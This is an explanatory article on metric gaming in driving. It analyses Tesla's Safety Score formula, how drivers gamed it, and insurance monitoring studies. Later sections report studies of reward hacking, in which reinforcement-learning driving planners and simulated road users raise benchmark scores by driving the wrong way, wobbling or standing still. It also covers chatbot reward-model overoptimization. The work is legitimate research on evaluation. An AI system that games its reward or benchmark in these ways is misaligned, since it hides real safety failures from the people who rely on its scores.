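Tesla's Safety Score does not count hard braking while FSD, Autosteer or adaptive cruise control is on, or for five seconds afterward. A driver who takes over from FSD and brakes hard to avoid a crash therefore loses no points. This is sensible, since a penalty would discourage people from intervening.

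The Safety Score measures hard braking as a share of braking time rather than a count of hard stops, so a change in the figure may not reflect a change in how much a driver brakes hard. Suppose that in one day a driver slows at more than 0.1 g for 150 seconds, including 3 seconds above 0.3 g. The figure is 2%. Another 150 seconds of gentle braking, between 0.1 g and 0.3 g, would halve it to 1% without removing any hard stops. A driver who learned to anticipate traffic and cut both kinds of braking in half would still have 2%.

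### Working the version 3.0 formula

Tesla first predicts how many collisions the driver would have per million miles. It starts from 0.3278 and multiplies by each multiplier in the table, raised to the power of its input. A figure of 2% counts as 2. The score is then

118.83 − 57.44 × predicted collisions.

When every input is zero, the multipliers all equal 1, so the prediction is 0.3278 and the score is 100. If hard braking rises to 2% and the other inputs stay at zero, the prediction is 0.3278 × 1.2590², or 0.520, and the score is about 89.

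| Driving | Predicted collisions per million miles | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs zero | 0.328 | 100 |
| Hard braking 1% | 0.413 | 95.1 |
| Hard braking 2% | 0.520 | 89.0 |
| Excessive speeding 10% | 0.484 | 91.0 |
| Unsafe following 10% | 0.334 | 99.6 |
| Unsafe following 100%, with no cap | 0.396 | 96.1 |
| Hard braking 2%, half of all miles on FSD | – | 94.5 |

A driver gets a perfect score by having no penalized events. This can happen because the driver anticipates hazards well, has an easy route, or fails to brake for a hazard and is lucky.

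The formula predicts 59% more collisions at 2% hard braking than at zero, so a driver with a score of 89 has a strong reason to spend less time braking above 0.3 g. The score rises by the same amount whether the driver does this by starting to slow earlier or by not slowing enough.

Following too closely lowers the Safety Score very little. A driver with 10% unsafe following loses only 0.4 points, so backing off barely raises the score unless the extra distance also prevents hard braking. Even a driver who was less than a second behind the next car for all the time Tesla counts would lose 3.9 points, compared with 4.9 for 1% hard braking.

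The extra 5.5 points in the last row come from a rule rather than a measurement. Tesla scores every FSD mile at 100 and averages those miles with the rest, so a driver who scores 89 by hand and uses FSD for half their miles gets 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 89, or 94.5, without driving any better by hand. Cutting hard braking from 2% to 1% would have raised the score by about the same amount. The rule helps the worst manual drivers most. Someone who scores 60 by hand but uses FSD for 90% of their miles gets 96, more than a driver who scores 95 and never uses it.

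Tesla sells both FSD and the insurance, so it has a commercial reason to reward FSD use. BASENOR's *Tesla Safety Score v3.0 Is Live*, a vendor's blog post from April 2026, defends the fixed score of 100 for FSD driving on the grounds that FSD miles correlate with lower collision rates. Even if they do, FSD may not be the cause, since people may use it on easier roads and a supervising driver prevents some of its mistakes. The fixed score also rates an uneventful FSD trip and one with several emergency takeovers as equally safe.

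### Predicting a crash and preventing one

Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to the name "Safety Score" as soon as the score came out. In a post reproduced by autoevolution, he argued that Tesla had built a "risk score" from correlations, as insurers typically do. Correlations are enough for setting insurance prices, but advice to drivers has to rest on causes. Tesla's multipliers don't show that avoiding a recorded event prevents a crash.

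In an invented example, a distracted driver is late to notice ten hazards a year, brakes hard for all of them, and still crashes in one case out of 100. An attentive driver is late to notice only two, and brakes and crashes at the same rates in those cases. Their expected crashes are 0.1 and 0.02 a year, so a formula fitted to these two drivers would predict their expected crashes exactly from their hard stops.

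Now the distracted driver tries to protect their score by not braking hard for two of the ten hazards, each of which then has a 50% chance of ending in a crash. Hard stops fall to eight, so the formula predicts 0.08 crashes. The actual expected number is 8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.5, or 1.08, more than ten times what it was before. If the driver had put the phone away and noticed only two hazards late, hard stops and crashes would both have fallen. Avoiding hard stops to protect the score is an especially harmful form of the causal Goodhart effect described earlier, because it causes crashes.

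The same reasoning may explain why unsafe following has such a small multiplier. Tailgating leads to sudden stops, which the hard-braking input already counts. Once the formula includes hard braking, following distance may add little to the prediction, even if it causes the braking. A driver who reads the multipliers as advice would conclude that tailgating hardly matters.

Tesla fitted version 3.0 of the score to more than 26.5 billion miles of driving. That much data makes the correlations precise, but it doesn't establish that they are causal.

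### What drivers said they did

The best-known evidence that drivers gamed the score is a single post. Within days of the launch, an owner wrote that he had raised his score to 95 by running yellow lights, rolling through stop signs and "not braking for the cyclist who crossed against the red." He also said he drove around the block a few times before going home. Vice called the post a prime example of Goodhart's law. Jalopnik quoted it too, but conceded that the owner may have been joking. His methods would still have worked. Even the trips around the block would have helped, because extra gentle stops lower the hard-braking figure.

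Other drivers complained of losing points for doing the right thing. In CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Safety Score Algorithm Is Extremely Sensitive*, an owner described losing points for stopping at a yellow light he had expected and at a crosswalk where parents and children were starting to cross. He expected the penalty both times but stopped anyway. CleanTechnica's *How to Get a Tesla Safety Score of 100* (2021) advised readers to "never touch the brake pedal" and questioned whether unsafe following counted at all.

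These anecdotes from enthusiasts can't show how many people drove more dangerously. CleanTechnica's *I’d Bet Tesla’s “Safety Score” Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021) says the posts about hitting animals or people to save points were obvious jokes. Its author thought it more plausible that someone would run a stop sign on an empty road, and a colleague had heard of a driver doing that.

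Consumer Reports, a product-testing organization, checked part of the complaint with an accelerometer. According to autoevolution, letting the car slow from 25 mph to a stop was enough to reach 0.3 g. Teslas slow noticeably when the driver lifts off the accelerator because the motor recovers energy, so a light touch on the brake could easily push an ordinary stop over the threshold. In the tests, only a stop at 0.5 g felt even moderately hard.

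The threshold is also why yellow lights cause trouble. Braking at a steady 0.3 g, a car going 40 mph needs about 180 feet to stop, plus about 60 feet if the driver takes a second to react. A driver who is closer than that when the light changes has to either brake harder and lose points or keep going.

Some of the ways owners gamed the score were harmless or even useful. InsideEVs reports that owners coasted toward intersections and chose routes with fewer traffic lights. Changing the route can raise a score without improving anyone's driving, although it may also lower the risk of a crash.

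### Changes to the formula

Musk called the first version "very much a beta calculation," and Tesla has revised it several times. The table shows how many points a driver would lose from a score of 100 for the same record under four versions, with one input changed at a time.

| Version | 2% hard braking | 10% unsafe following | 5% excessive speeding | 10 collision warnings per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
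| Original (2021) | 4.2 | 0.2 | Not counted | 2.4 |
| 2.1 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2.2 (2025) | 11.7 | 0.6 | 2.8 | Not counted |
| 3.0 (2026) | 11.0 | 0.4 | 4.1 | Not counted |

By version 2.1, Tesla had stopped counting hard braking while the car detects a yellow light, though braking hard for a cyclist or a child still lowers the score. The change removes a reason to run yellow lights, but the car's cameras can miss the signal in bad weather or darkness, and older cars don't have the feature.

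Consumer Reports suggested that Tesla give drivers points for braking for cyclists and pedestrians. That would create a problem if drivers could earn more points by braking late and hard than by slowing down early. Tesla could avoid this by excluding such stops from the score, as it does for yellow lights, but that would also hide cases in which the driver wasn't paying attention.

The original formula ignored speeding, which the University of Waterloo researchers found to be the best predictor of crashes among the insured drivers they studied. When Tesla added speeding to the formula, it counted only time above 85 mph. Version 2.2 also counted driving 20% faster than the vehicle ahead. A driver doing 60 mph on an empty street with a 30 mph limit would still lose no points for speeding.

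Tesla also closed a loophole in how the score counted forward collision warnings, the alerts a car gives when it calculates that a crash is likely. At first, the score excluded warnings that occurred on Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, but included Autopilot miles in the rate of warnings per 1,000 miles. One warning in 50 miles of manual driving is a rate of 20, which lowered the score by about 5 points. Another 150 miles on Autopilot that day would have cut the rate to 5 and the deduction to about 1 point. Version 2.1 counted only miles driven without Autosteer.

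Under version 2.1, forward collision warnings alone could lower a score from 100 to about 68. Tesla removed them from the score in version 2.2. Drivers had complained that their cars gave warnings when nothing was there. InsideEVs reported on a proposed class action from 2023 alleging that random warnings had lowered scores and raised premiums. In a similar case, a customer says he paid $319.45 for insurance in August 2024, when his score was 67, according to *Tesla Forward Collision Warning Lawsuit Survives Dismissal Motion*.

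These are allegations, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* describes a 2021 software error that could trigger false warnings in some Teslas. Insurance Business' *Possible lawsuit pressures Tesla to remove collision alerts from safety score program* links the removal to the litigation, though Tesla's list of changes doesn't give a reason. Drivers are no longer penalized for false warnings, but Tesla also lost a record of real close calls.

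Teslarati suggests that Tesla slightly increased the weights on hard braking and unsafe following to make up for the missing warnings. The published formulas support this only for hard braking, whose penalty doubled. The multiplier for unsafe following went down, and its penalty in points stayed about the same.

The multiplier for hard braking rose with each version in the table, from 1.127 in the original to 1.259 in version 3.0. If widespread gaming had weakened the link between hard braking and crashes, the multiplier would probably have fallen as Tesla refitted the formula to newer data. The increase is only weak evidence against gaming, because Tesla changed other inputs at the same time, and many drivers in its data may never have tried to raise their scores.

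### Braking earlier and keeping more distance

Tesla advises drivers to brake early and stay several car lengths behind the vehicle in front. Both are legitimate ways to improve the score. As with the robotaxis, braking sooner makes stops gentler, and the extra room makes a collision less likely.

A CleanTechnica writer says in a favorable article that this happened to him. While trying to raise his score from 99 to 100, he watched his following distance closely and tried to foresee every stop, which he called a "grandpa style of driving." He expected some of these habits to last. His account is as anecdotal as the post about the cyclist, but the behavior he describes is easier to sustain than ignoring hazards, which eventually leads to a crash.

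*Tesla Says Safety Score Users Are 30% Less Likely To Crash* (Mihalascu, 2021) reports a statistic Tesla released in October 2021, about four weeks after the launch, when 150,000 cars were using the score. Careful drivers may have been more willing to let Tesla score them, so the 30% figure doesn't measure how much anyone's driving changed.

### Studies of insurance monitoring

Insurers were monitoring drivers well before Tesla did. Customers typically plug a small device into the car, and the insurer offers discounts for good driving. Ben-Shahar (2023), a legal scholar, calls this monitoring a major new safety technology and contrasts it with speed cameras, which deter speeding only nearby.

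*Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) studied new customers of a large US insurer in 15 states. About 40,500 of 135,500 customers chose to have their driving monitored, for up to 26 weeks. The monitoring device beeped at each hard stop. Customers could earn a permanent discount of up to 25%, and the average discount was 12%. The insurer never raised anyone's premium because of the data.

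The raw average fell from 5.5 hard stops a day in the first week to fewer than 3 in the last, but some of the drivers with the most hard stops had dropped out by then. The researchers therefore compared each driver with their own first week and estimated a 21% reduction after six months. Women went from 5.55 hard stops a day to 3.92, and men from 3.64 to 3.02. Most of the improvement came in the first six weeks, and it lasted while the device was in the car. The drivers didn't drive any less.

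Drivers improved more in states where premiums were higher, which suggests that both money and the beeping influenced them. *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*, the published version, says only that economic incentives "correlate with" greater improvement. The study had no driving data from before monitoring began and no braking data for customers who declined it.

A more basic limitation is that the insurer rewarded customers partly for avoiding hard braking. Soleymanian and colleagues conclude that monitored customers became safer drivers, but the 21% drop in hard braking shows only that they responded to the reward. They could have braked hard less often by anticipating traffic better or by rolling through yellow lights.

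*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied more than a million drivers at a large US insurer in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. The insurer monitored volunteers for up to six months and told them it rewarded avoiding harsh braking, high speed, night driving and high mileage. The study used insurance claims, which the monitoring score did not include.

In their main comparison, a difference-in-differences, Jin and Vasserman measured how each volunteer's claims changed after monitoring ended and subtracted the change among unmonitored customers over the same stage of their policies. Claims were 23% lower during the monitored period. On average, volunteers used the device for only about 142 days of a six-month period, so they estimate that monitoring for the full period would have reduced claims by about 30%. They found no such difference when they repeated the comparison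 between later periods, in which nobody was monitored.

This is much better evidence that monitoring can make people safer, because drivers couldn't lower their claims just by keeping the device quiet. But it doesn't isolate the effect of discouraging hard braking. Some of the reduction could have come from driving less, which the program also rewarded, and the volunteers may have been unusually able to change their habits. Claims rose again once monitoring stopped, so the new habits may not have lasted.

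Jin and Vasserman also found that volunteers were safer to begin with. The change in behavior explained only 64% of the gap in claims between volunteers and other customers during the monitored period. If the same share applied to Tesla's 30% figure, about 19 percentage points would come from changed driving and the rest from differences in who signed up.

Neither insurer told its customers exactly how it calculated discounts. Customers knew that harsh braking counted against them, but couldn't work out that one habit counted 30 times as much as another. Tesla publishes its whole formula, which is fairer to customers and makes outside analysis possible, but also shows drivers which shortcuts raise their scores most. In 2021 it also offered a scarce prize to the drivers with scores closest to 100, which gave them a stronger reason to pursue the last point than a modest discount would. The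 insurers' encouraging results may therefore not apply to Tesla's score.

Tesla could test whether doubling the penalty for hard braking in version 2.2 made drivers safer by comparing its insurance customers' claims. Outside California, it moved customers to the new version when they renewed their policies, so for several months in 2025 similar drivers in the same state were scored with different formulas. Tesla's public descriptions of the score don't include a comparison of these drivers' claims.

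## Driving software trained on a safety score

A Tesla owner who wants a higher Safety Score without driving more safely has to find a shortcut and decide whether to take it. Reinforcement learning automates the search, and a shortcut that the reward doesn't penalize can score as well as better driving. Researchers now use this method to train planners, the software that chooses a car's path and speed, and often base the reward on the same measures that benchmarks use to grade the planner.

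In 2021, Bradley Knox and colleagues applied eight sanity checks to the rewards used in published research on autonomous driving and found flaws in nearly all of them. One check is to calculate how often a car could crash and still score higher than if it stayed parked. If a planner earns 1 point per kilometer and loses 50 per collision, driving scores higher than parking as long as the car crashes less than once every 50 kilometers. The field has kept growing, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covered about 100 papers that used a single simulator, CARLA.

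### Time-to-collision and its blind spot

Many driving rewards and benchmarks include time-to-collision. For one car following another, the formula is

time-to-collision = gap / (follower's speed − leader's speed).

A car doing 30 meters per second, 40 meters behind one doing 20, has a time-to-collision of 4 seconds. If the car behind is no faster than the one ahead, the gap isn't closing and there is no finite time-to-collision. *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) uses the lowest time-to-collision in each simulated drive, along with other measures, to label the drive as safe, inefficient or unsafe.

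The formula assumes that both cars keep their present speeds, so it doesn't detect the danger of tailgating. Suppose two cars are traveling at 30 m/s (67 mph), 6 meters apart. The leader brakes at 6 m/s², and the follower brakes equally hard one second later. During that second the leader covers 27 meters and the follower 30, which cuts the gap to 3 meters. The follower is now 6 m/s faster, and because both cars are slowing at the same rate, it closes the remaining 3 meters in half a second. The cars collide 1.5 seconds after the leader began to brake.

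Before the leader braked, the two vehicles had no finite time-to-collision. The same would have been true at 29 meters apart, even though the follower needs more than 30 meters to avoid hitting the leader. A reward based only on time-to-collision therefore does not reward a planner for backing off in advance. Following time, which Tesla's score includes, would reveal the problem, since a 6-meter gap at this speed is only 0.2 seconds.

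### The Predictive Driver Model Score

NAVSIM, a benchmark that Daniel Dauner and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines time-to-collision with four other measures. Each test scene comes from a recording of real traffic. The planner receives sensor data and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simulator computes how a car would follow that path while other road users move as they did in the recording.

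Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, give the formula for the resulting Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

- NC, for "no at-fault collision," is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a stationary object, and 0 if it causes any other collision.
- DAC, drivable-area compliance, is 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 if it doesn't.
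- EP, ego progress, runs from 0 to 1 and compares the distance covered along the route with that of a reference planner.
- TTC and C are 1 if the car passes fixed limits for time-to-collision and comfort, and 0 if it fails them.

If either of the first two terms is zero, the whole score is zero. The invented examples below all stay on the road and pass the comfort test.

| Four-second drive | NC | EP | TTC | PDMS |
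|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.917 |
| Faster, still safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faster, but too close to another car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.583 |
| Stays parked | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.583 |
| Hits a moving car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gates are strict within each scene, but the benchmark averages scores across scenes, so good scores in some can offset collisions in others. A planner that drove cautiously everywhere would average 0.917. A planner that made full progress would score higher even if it caused a collision in 8% of scenes, provided the rest were perfect. Training still discourages each collision, but a faster driving style can average higher despite causing a few more collisions.

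### Using the score as a reward

*RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows a small version of this trade-off. The team started with a model trained to imitate human driving and ran it on the training scenes to find where it hit something or left the road. For each failure, the simulator identified what went wrong and when. The team then searched a bank of human trajectories for a safe one close to the failed path, and trained the model to produce both the diagnosis and the correction.

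In the last step, reinforcement learning, the team compared two rewards from the same starting point. The figures are averages on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Reward | NC | DAC | TTC | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| PDMS | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Layered reward | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

Using PDMS itself as the reward raised the score by 2.5 points, mostly through faster progress and fewer departures from the road. But the collision (NC) and time-to-collision (TTC) results got worse. Over the benchmark's 12,146 test scenes, a half-point drop in NC means about 60 more scenes with an at-fault collision, and a one-point drop in TTC means about 120 more failures.

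The layered reward prevents progress from compensating for danger. Let *F* be 1 if a path passes the collision, road and time-to-collision tests, and 0 otherwise. *S* is a safety score from 0 to 1 that reflects how much room the car had and how late any violation came, and *P* is progress. The reward is

2*F* + (1 − 0.5*F*) × *S* + 0.25 × *F* × *P*.

An unsafe path earns at most 1 and a safe one at least 2, so an unsafe path always ranks below a safe one, however much progress it makes. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, *S* also distinguishes a near miss from a wide margin.

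Even so, the layered reward wasn't enough by itself. When Sun and colleagues skipped the correction training and applied the reward directly to the imitation model, the overall score, PDMS, rose from 87.7 to 91.2, but two safety scores fell: NC from 98.6 to 97.8 and TTC from 95.4 to 94.1. One possible reason is that in many scenes every path the model samples is safe, so only margin and progress separate the paths. Training can then favor faster driving that proves unsafe in other scenes.

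The full RefineDrive system scored 91.7. Sun and colleagues tested it on scenes it hadn't trained on, but its reward included NC, DAC, TTC and progress, so those measures were not held out. On an extended version of the benchmark, RefineDrive ranked second-lowest of seven systems on driving in the correct direction and on keeping to its lane. Its reward included neither measure. Without scores from before the training, these rankings don't show that the reward caused the weakness.

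*CARE-Drive* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train two add-on modules, one to correct the positions in a planned path and one to correct the car's heading. Together they raised the average PDMS from 86.5 to 88.8, but they also caused some new failures that the average doesn't show. In a random sample of test scenes, the corrections improved the collision result in 50 and worsened it in 33.

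For part of the training, Ma and colleagues added a progress bonus for paths with perfect scores on collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. This raised PDMS by 0.10 points over continued training on the original reward, while doubling the bonus lowered it by 0.02. Other comparisons between versions of the system had 95% confidence intervals several tenths of a point wide, so the 0.10-point gain may be noise.

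Ma and colleagues also tried subtracting an explicit penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. Average risk, measured by the same two failures, was higher with the penalty: 0.0575 and 0.0585 in two versions, compared with 0.0567 without it. In the second version, scenes with a collision fell from 204 to 201, but scenes in which the car left the road rose from 497 to 522. They point out that a tiny change in a path can flip these results from pass to fail, which makes them hard to train on.

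Other systems learn from an estimate of the score. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a model to predict PDMS and uses the prediction as the reward, although predicted scores still differ from calculated ones. *RAPiD* (2026) trains a critic, a model that rates possible paths, on a related score. The same critic guides training and later selects the car's path, so its selection is not an independent check on the training.

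Researchers can sometimes find a loophole in a score before training on it. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a benchmark that compares a planned path with human-rated paths, but only at 3 and 5 seconds. A path could stray between those times without losing points. The planner could also learn to match whichever highly rated path was easiest to copy. For training, the researchers checked the path every second and combined the human-rated paths in a way the planner couldn't influence. They kept the standard score for the final test.

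### What planners do where the score is blind

PDMS gives no weight to whether a car drives in the right direction. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this with 42 pairs of paths that were nearly identical in every scored respect, but one path in each pair went the wrong way along a lane. The wrong-way paths covered an average of 8.8 meters against traffic. The mean difference in PDMS between paired paths was 0.00002.

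The team then checked whether planners got worse in these blind spots after researchers optimized them for PDMS or a similar reward. The table shows results before and after reinforcement learning. Direction is the average score, from 0 to 100, for driving the right way. Wobble is how unevenly the planned path changes heading, in radians, and lower is better.

| Planner | PDMS | Direction | Wobble |
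|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller model | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, larger model | 86.9 → 90.3 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive, version 1 → 2 | 88.1 → 90.9 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

All five scores rose, but direction and wobble, which the scores don't measure, both clearly worsened in three cases. Qwen-Drive's small decline in direction could be chance. NoRD improved on both measures, possibly because it started from a much lower score and had more ordinary mistakes to correct.

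Wobble in the planned path barely affects the score, for two reasons. First, the simulated car follows the path using a controller that smooths out much of the wobble before scoring. In the smaller ReCogDrive model, peak planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² after reinforcement learning, but the peak in the simulated drive rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Second, the comfort test is very lenient, and planners failed it in only 0.14% of cases. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive's paths enough to remove more than 70% of the wobble, PDMS changed by less than 0.01 on its 0-to-1 scale.

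Passengers might never notice the wobble if a real car's controller smoothed the plan equally well. The loss of direction is harder to dismiss because it affects where the car goes.

### Simulated road users that stalled

Driving software can also satisfy a reward by not driving. *DriveMind* (2025) describes two earlier methods whose only reward was a penalty for collisions. Because moving earned no reward, one of them settled at almost zero speed.

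*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports a similar failure in simulated road users, which developers need for testing driving software. The paper's model learned from recorded traffic to generate the movements of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Users of the simulator can steer these movements toward higher scores for safety, staying on the road, speed or acceleration. Each score is a sum of penalties. Despite its name, the speed score rises as a road user slows down and is highest when the road user stands still.

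When the researchers asked an early version of the model for a higher speed score, the score rose by 51.3, compared with only 8.15 for the final version. The early version had achieved its result largely by suppressing movement.

| Version | Rise in speed score | Share standing still | Speed compared with recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, hard limits | 51.3 | 75.9% | 61% |
| Later, hard limits | 9.5 | 65.4% | 94% |
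| Final, soft limits | 8.15 | 65.1% | 94.7% |

The share standing still is high in every row partly because many road users in the data are parked or waiting. In the final version, about 63% stood still even without steering. The early version's drop to 61% of recorded speed is better evidence of its fault. Its safety score also rose by 2.18, more than three times the final version's rise, perhaps because stationary traffic has fewer close encounters.

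Lu and colleagues' repair concerned which road users receive a safety label in training. Under the hard limits, only those within 5 meters of another road user or less than 6 seconds from a collision did. Most therefore taught the model nothing about safety. The soft version labels everyone, but multiplies each risk by

*e*^(−distance/2 m) × *e*^(−time-to-collision/3 s),

so that its weight fades gradually instead of dropping to zero at a limit.

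Steering toward safety raised the safety score by 0.66 ± 0.10 with soft limits. In the later version with hard limits, it raised the score by 0.21 ± 0.22, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lu and colleagues caution that the two figures can't be compared directly because they come from different sets of labeled road users.

The soft limits probably didn't fix the stalling. The later version still had hard limits, but its road users stood still about as often as the final version's and moved at nearly the same speed. It had five times as much training as the early version and more information about the map, among other changes.

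The new formula has its own weakness. Because it multiplies the two factors, it gives a low weight to a distant road user approaching fast, although Lu and colleagues say that weight stays high. For example, a car 20 meters away and closing at 20 m/s would hit in one second, but its weight is only about 0.00003. Applied literally, the formula would also give zero weight to the tailgating cars in the earlier example, because they have no finite time-to-collision.

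Whether steering appeared to help road users stay on the road depended on how the researchers defined the score. Steering raised the score by 0.61 when they measured each road user against others on the same map. The same steering made behavior slightly worse, by 0.12, on a plain measure of leaving the road and getting close to its edge.

### Do higher scores carry over to closed-loop driving?

NAVSIM grades one four-second plan. In closed-loop driving, the car acts on its plan, observes what has changed and plans again, so small errors can accumulate. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls closed-loop evaluation the best match for this kind of training, because a planner's actions affect the situations it faces next.

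The best evidence that higher NAVSIM scores carry over to closed-loop driving is a comparison of published results in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It covers eight planners with scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 routes in which other traffic reacts to the car. The planners' rankings on the two tests had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical order. An older measure, the distance between a planned path and the one a human drove, had no significant correlation with closed-loop results.

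Progress was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.83. Time-to-collision reached 0.59 and avoiding collisions only 0.45, partly because almost every planner had a near-perfect collision score. The closed-loop score itself combines safety with route completion, multiplying the share of the route completed by a penalty for each violation. A car that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian still gets half the maximum score.

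The planner SafeDrive had the best collision, road and time-to-collision results on NAVSIM but ranked fifth of eight in closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute that ranking to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately, so those penalties shouldn't have lowered SafeDrive's score, although running out of time might have.

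Eight planners are a small sample, and they differ in design, sensors and training data. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research in which errors on recorded driving were a good predictor of closed-loop failures within one family of models but not across families. As with hard braking on different roads, a correlation between planners doesn't show what happens when someone optimizes one planner for the score.

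Zhu and colleagues tested that more directly. They ran planners through 288 difficult scenes in closed loop, replanning every half second, and compared each planner before and after optimization. In one condition, a controller steered a simulated car along the plan, much as in NAVSIM's own scoring. In the other, called playback, the car moved exactly as planned. The table gives PDMS on a scale of 0 to 100.

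| Planner | With a controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller model | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive, larger model | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |
| TOAD | 84.3 → 91.6 | 76.1 → 85.4 |

All five planners improved by 7 to 22 points with a controller, but three got much worse with playback. Optimization cut the number of times Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27 with a controller, but raised it from 26 to 111 with playback. NoRD improved either way, as did TOAD, which searches for a high-scoring path while driving instead of being retrained.

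Records from an earlier playback test suggest how Qwen-Drive failed. In 83% of its plans, the car was to slow down shortly. But half a second later, the next plan would set a speed for the same moment that was, on average, 2.2 m/s higher. Each plan could therefore call for slowing down while the car continued to speed up. Zhu and colleagues don't claim that this pattern explains the whole reversal.

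A real car can't follow a plan exactly, so the results with a controller are probably more relevant, and they are encouraging. They also show that the gain depends on the planner and controller together, so a developer who changed the controller after training would need to test the combination again.

Results on other benchmarks are less favorable. NAVSIM's second version makes driving direction a gate, adds measures such as lane keeping, and tests a planner again from positions it might have reached after its first plan. The two ReCogDrive models and Qwen-Drive gained 2.6 to 4.2 points on the original score but showed no detectable change on the new one. They stayed on the road more often and made more progress, but their consecutive plans became much less consistent in comfort. NoRD's overall score again improved, from 17.8 to 25.7.

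A planner's score also depends on how other traffic behaves. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a planner by self-play, in which copies of the same software control every car. In 1,000 busy scenes, the planner scored 59 out of 100 against the kind of traffic it had trained with, 45 against simple rule-based traffic and 37 against recorded human traffic. They conclude that it had overfitted to the traffic it trained with. Some of the drop has another cause, because two rule-based planners that had no training also scored higher against the self-play traffic than against the other two kinds.

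A benchmark can also be too easy to reveal such problems. Distelzweig and colleagues report that a simple program that follows its lane and checks for collisions beats several leading learned planners on a widely used set of scenes from nuPlan, another planning benchmark. Against rule-based traffic, a rule-based planner of this type scored 64 in randomly chosen scenes but 24 in the researchers' own busy scenes.

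### Research planners and cars on the road

These results all come from recordings and simulators, though much of the research has ties to industry. Zhu's team includes staff from Toyota InfoTech Labs, Ma's team works at a research institute of the Chinese carmaker Chery, and Wang's team works for the car-parts supplier Bosch. Their experiments show what happens when researchers optimize a planner for a benchmark score, but don't establish which signals those companies use to train the software in customers' cars.

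Signals from cars on the road would be less artificial than a simulator's, but they also have gaps. If a company rewarded its software for less hard braking, missing hazards could raise the reward, as in the earlier example of a stricter braking threshold. Rewarding fewer human interventions would penalize the software only for dangers that a driver noticed in time to act. A critic model could rate every moment of a drive, including those in which nobody braked or took over, but its ratings would be only as good as its training. To judge a company's claim to learn from its fleet, an outsider would need to know which of these signals the company uses in the reward and which it keeps aside to check the result.

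## Ways to train on a signal and still measure safety

A developer can train on a safety signal and still measure safety if it optimizes the signal less or checks the result against information it kept out of training. Optimizing less gives up part of the improvement, and the withheld information could have made the product better.

### Stopping before quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI measured how far a chatbot can be optimized against a reward model before its replies get worse. Because human ratings are expensive, they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality of a reply. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of replies labeled by the large model, then optimized a chatbot against the smaller models. As optimization continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the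 large model's scores peaked and then fell.

The team plotted quality against how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the trained chatbot's replies, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each reply has become. If *d* is the square root of that divergence, these formulas fit the gain in true quality well:

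- picking the best of *n* replies: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimization reduces it. Picking the best of *n* replies gives a divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) for this method and at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

Suppose α is 1, β is 0.25, and the score used to pick replies rises by exactly *d*. The best-of-*n* peak is then at *d* = 2, which takes about 147 replies.

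| Replies to choose from | *d* | Rise in the score used for picking | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

The developer cannot tell from the third column that it should stop at 147. To find the peak, it needs an estimate of true quality, such as expert grades on samples from several stages of training.

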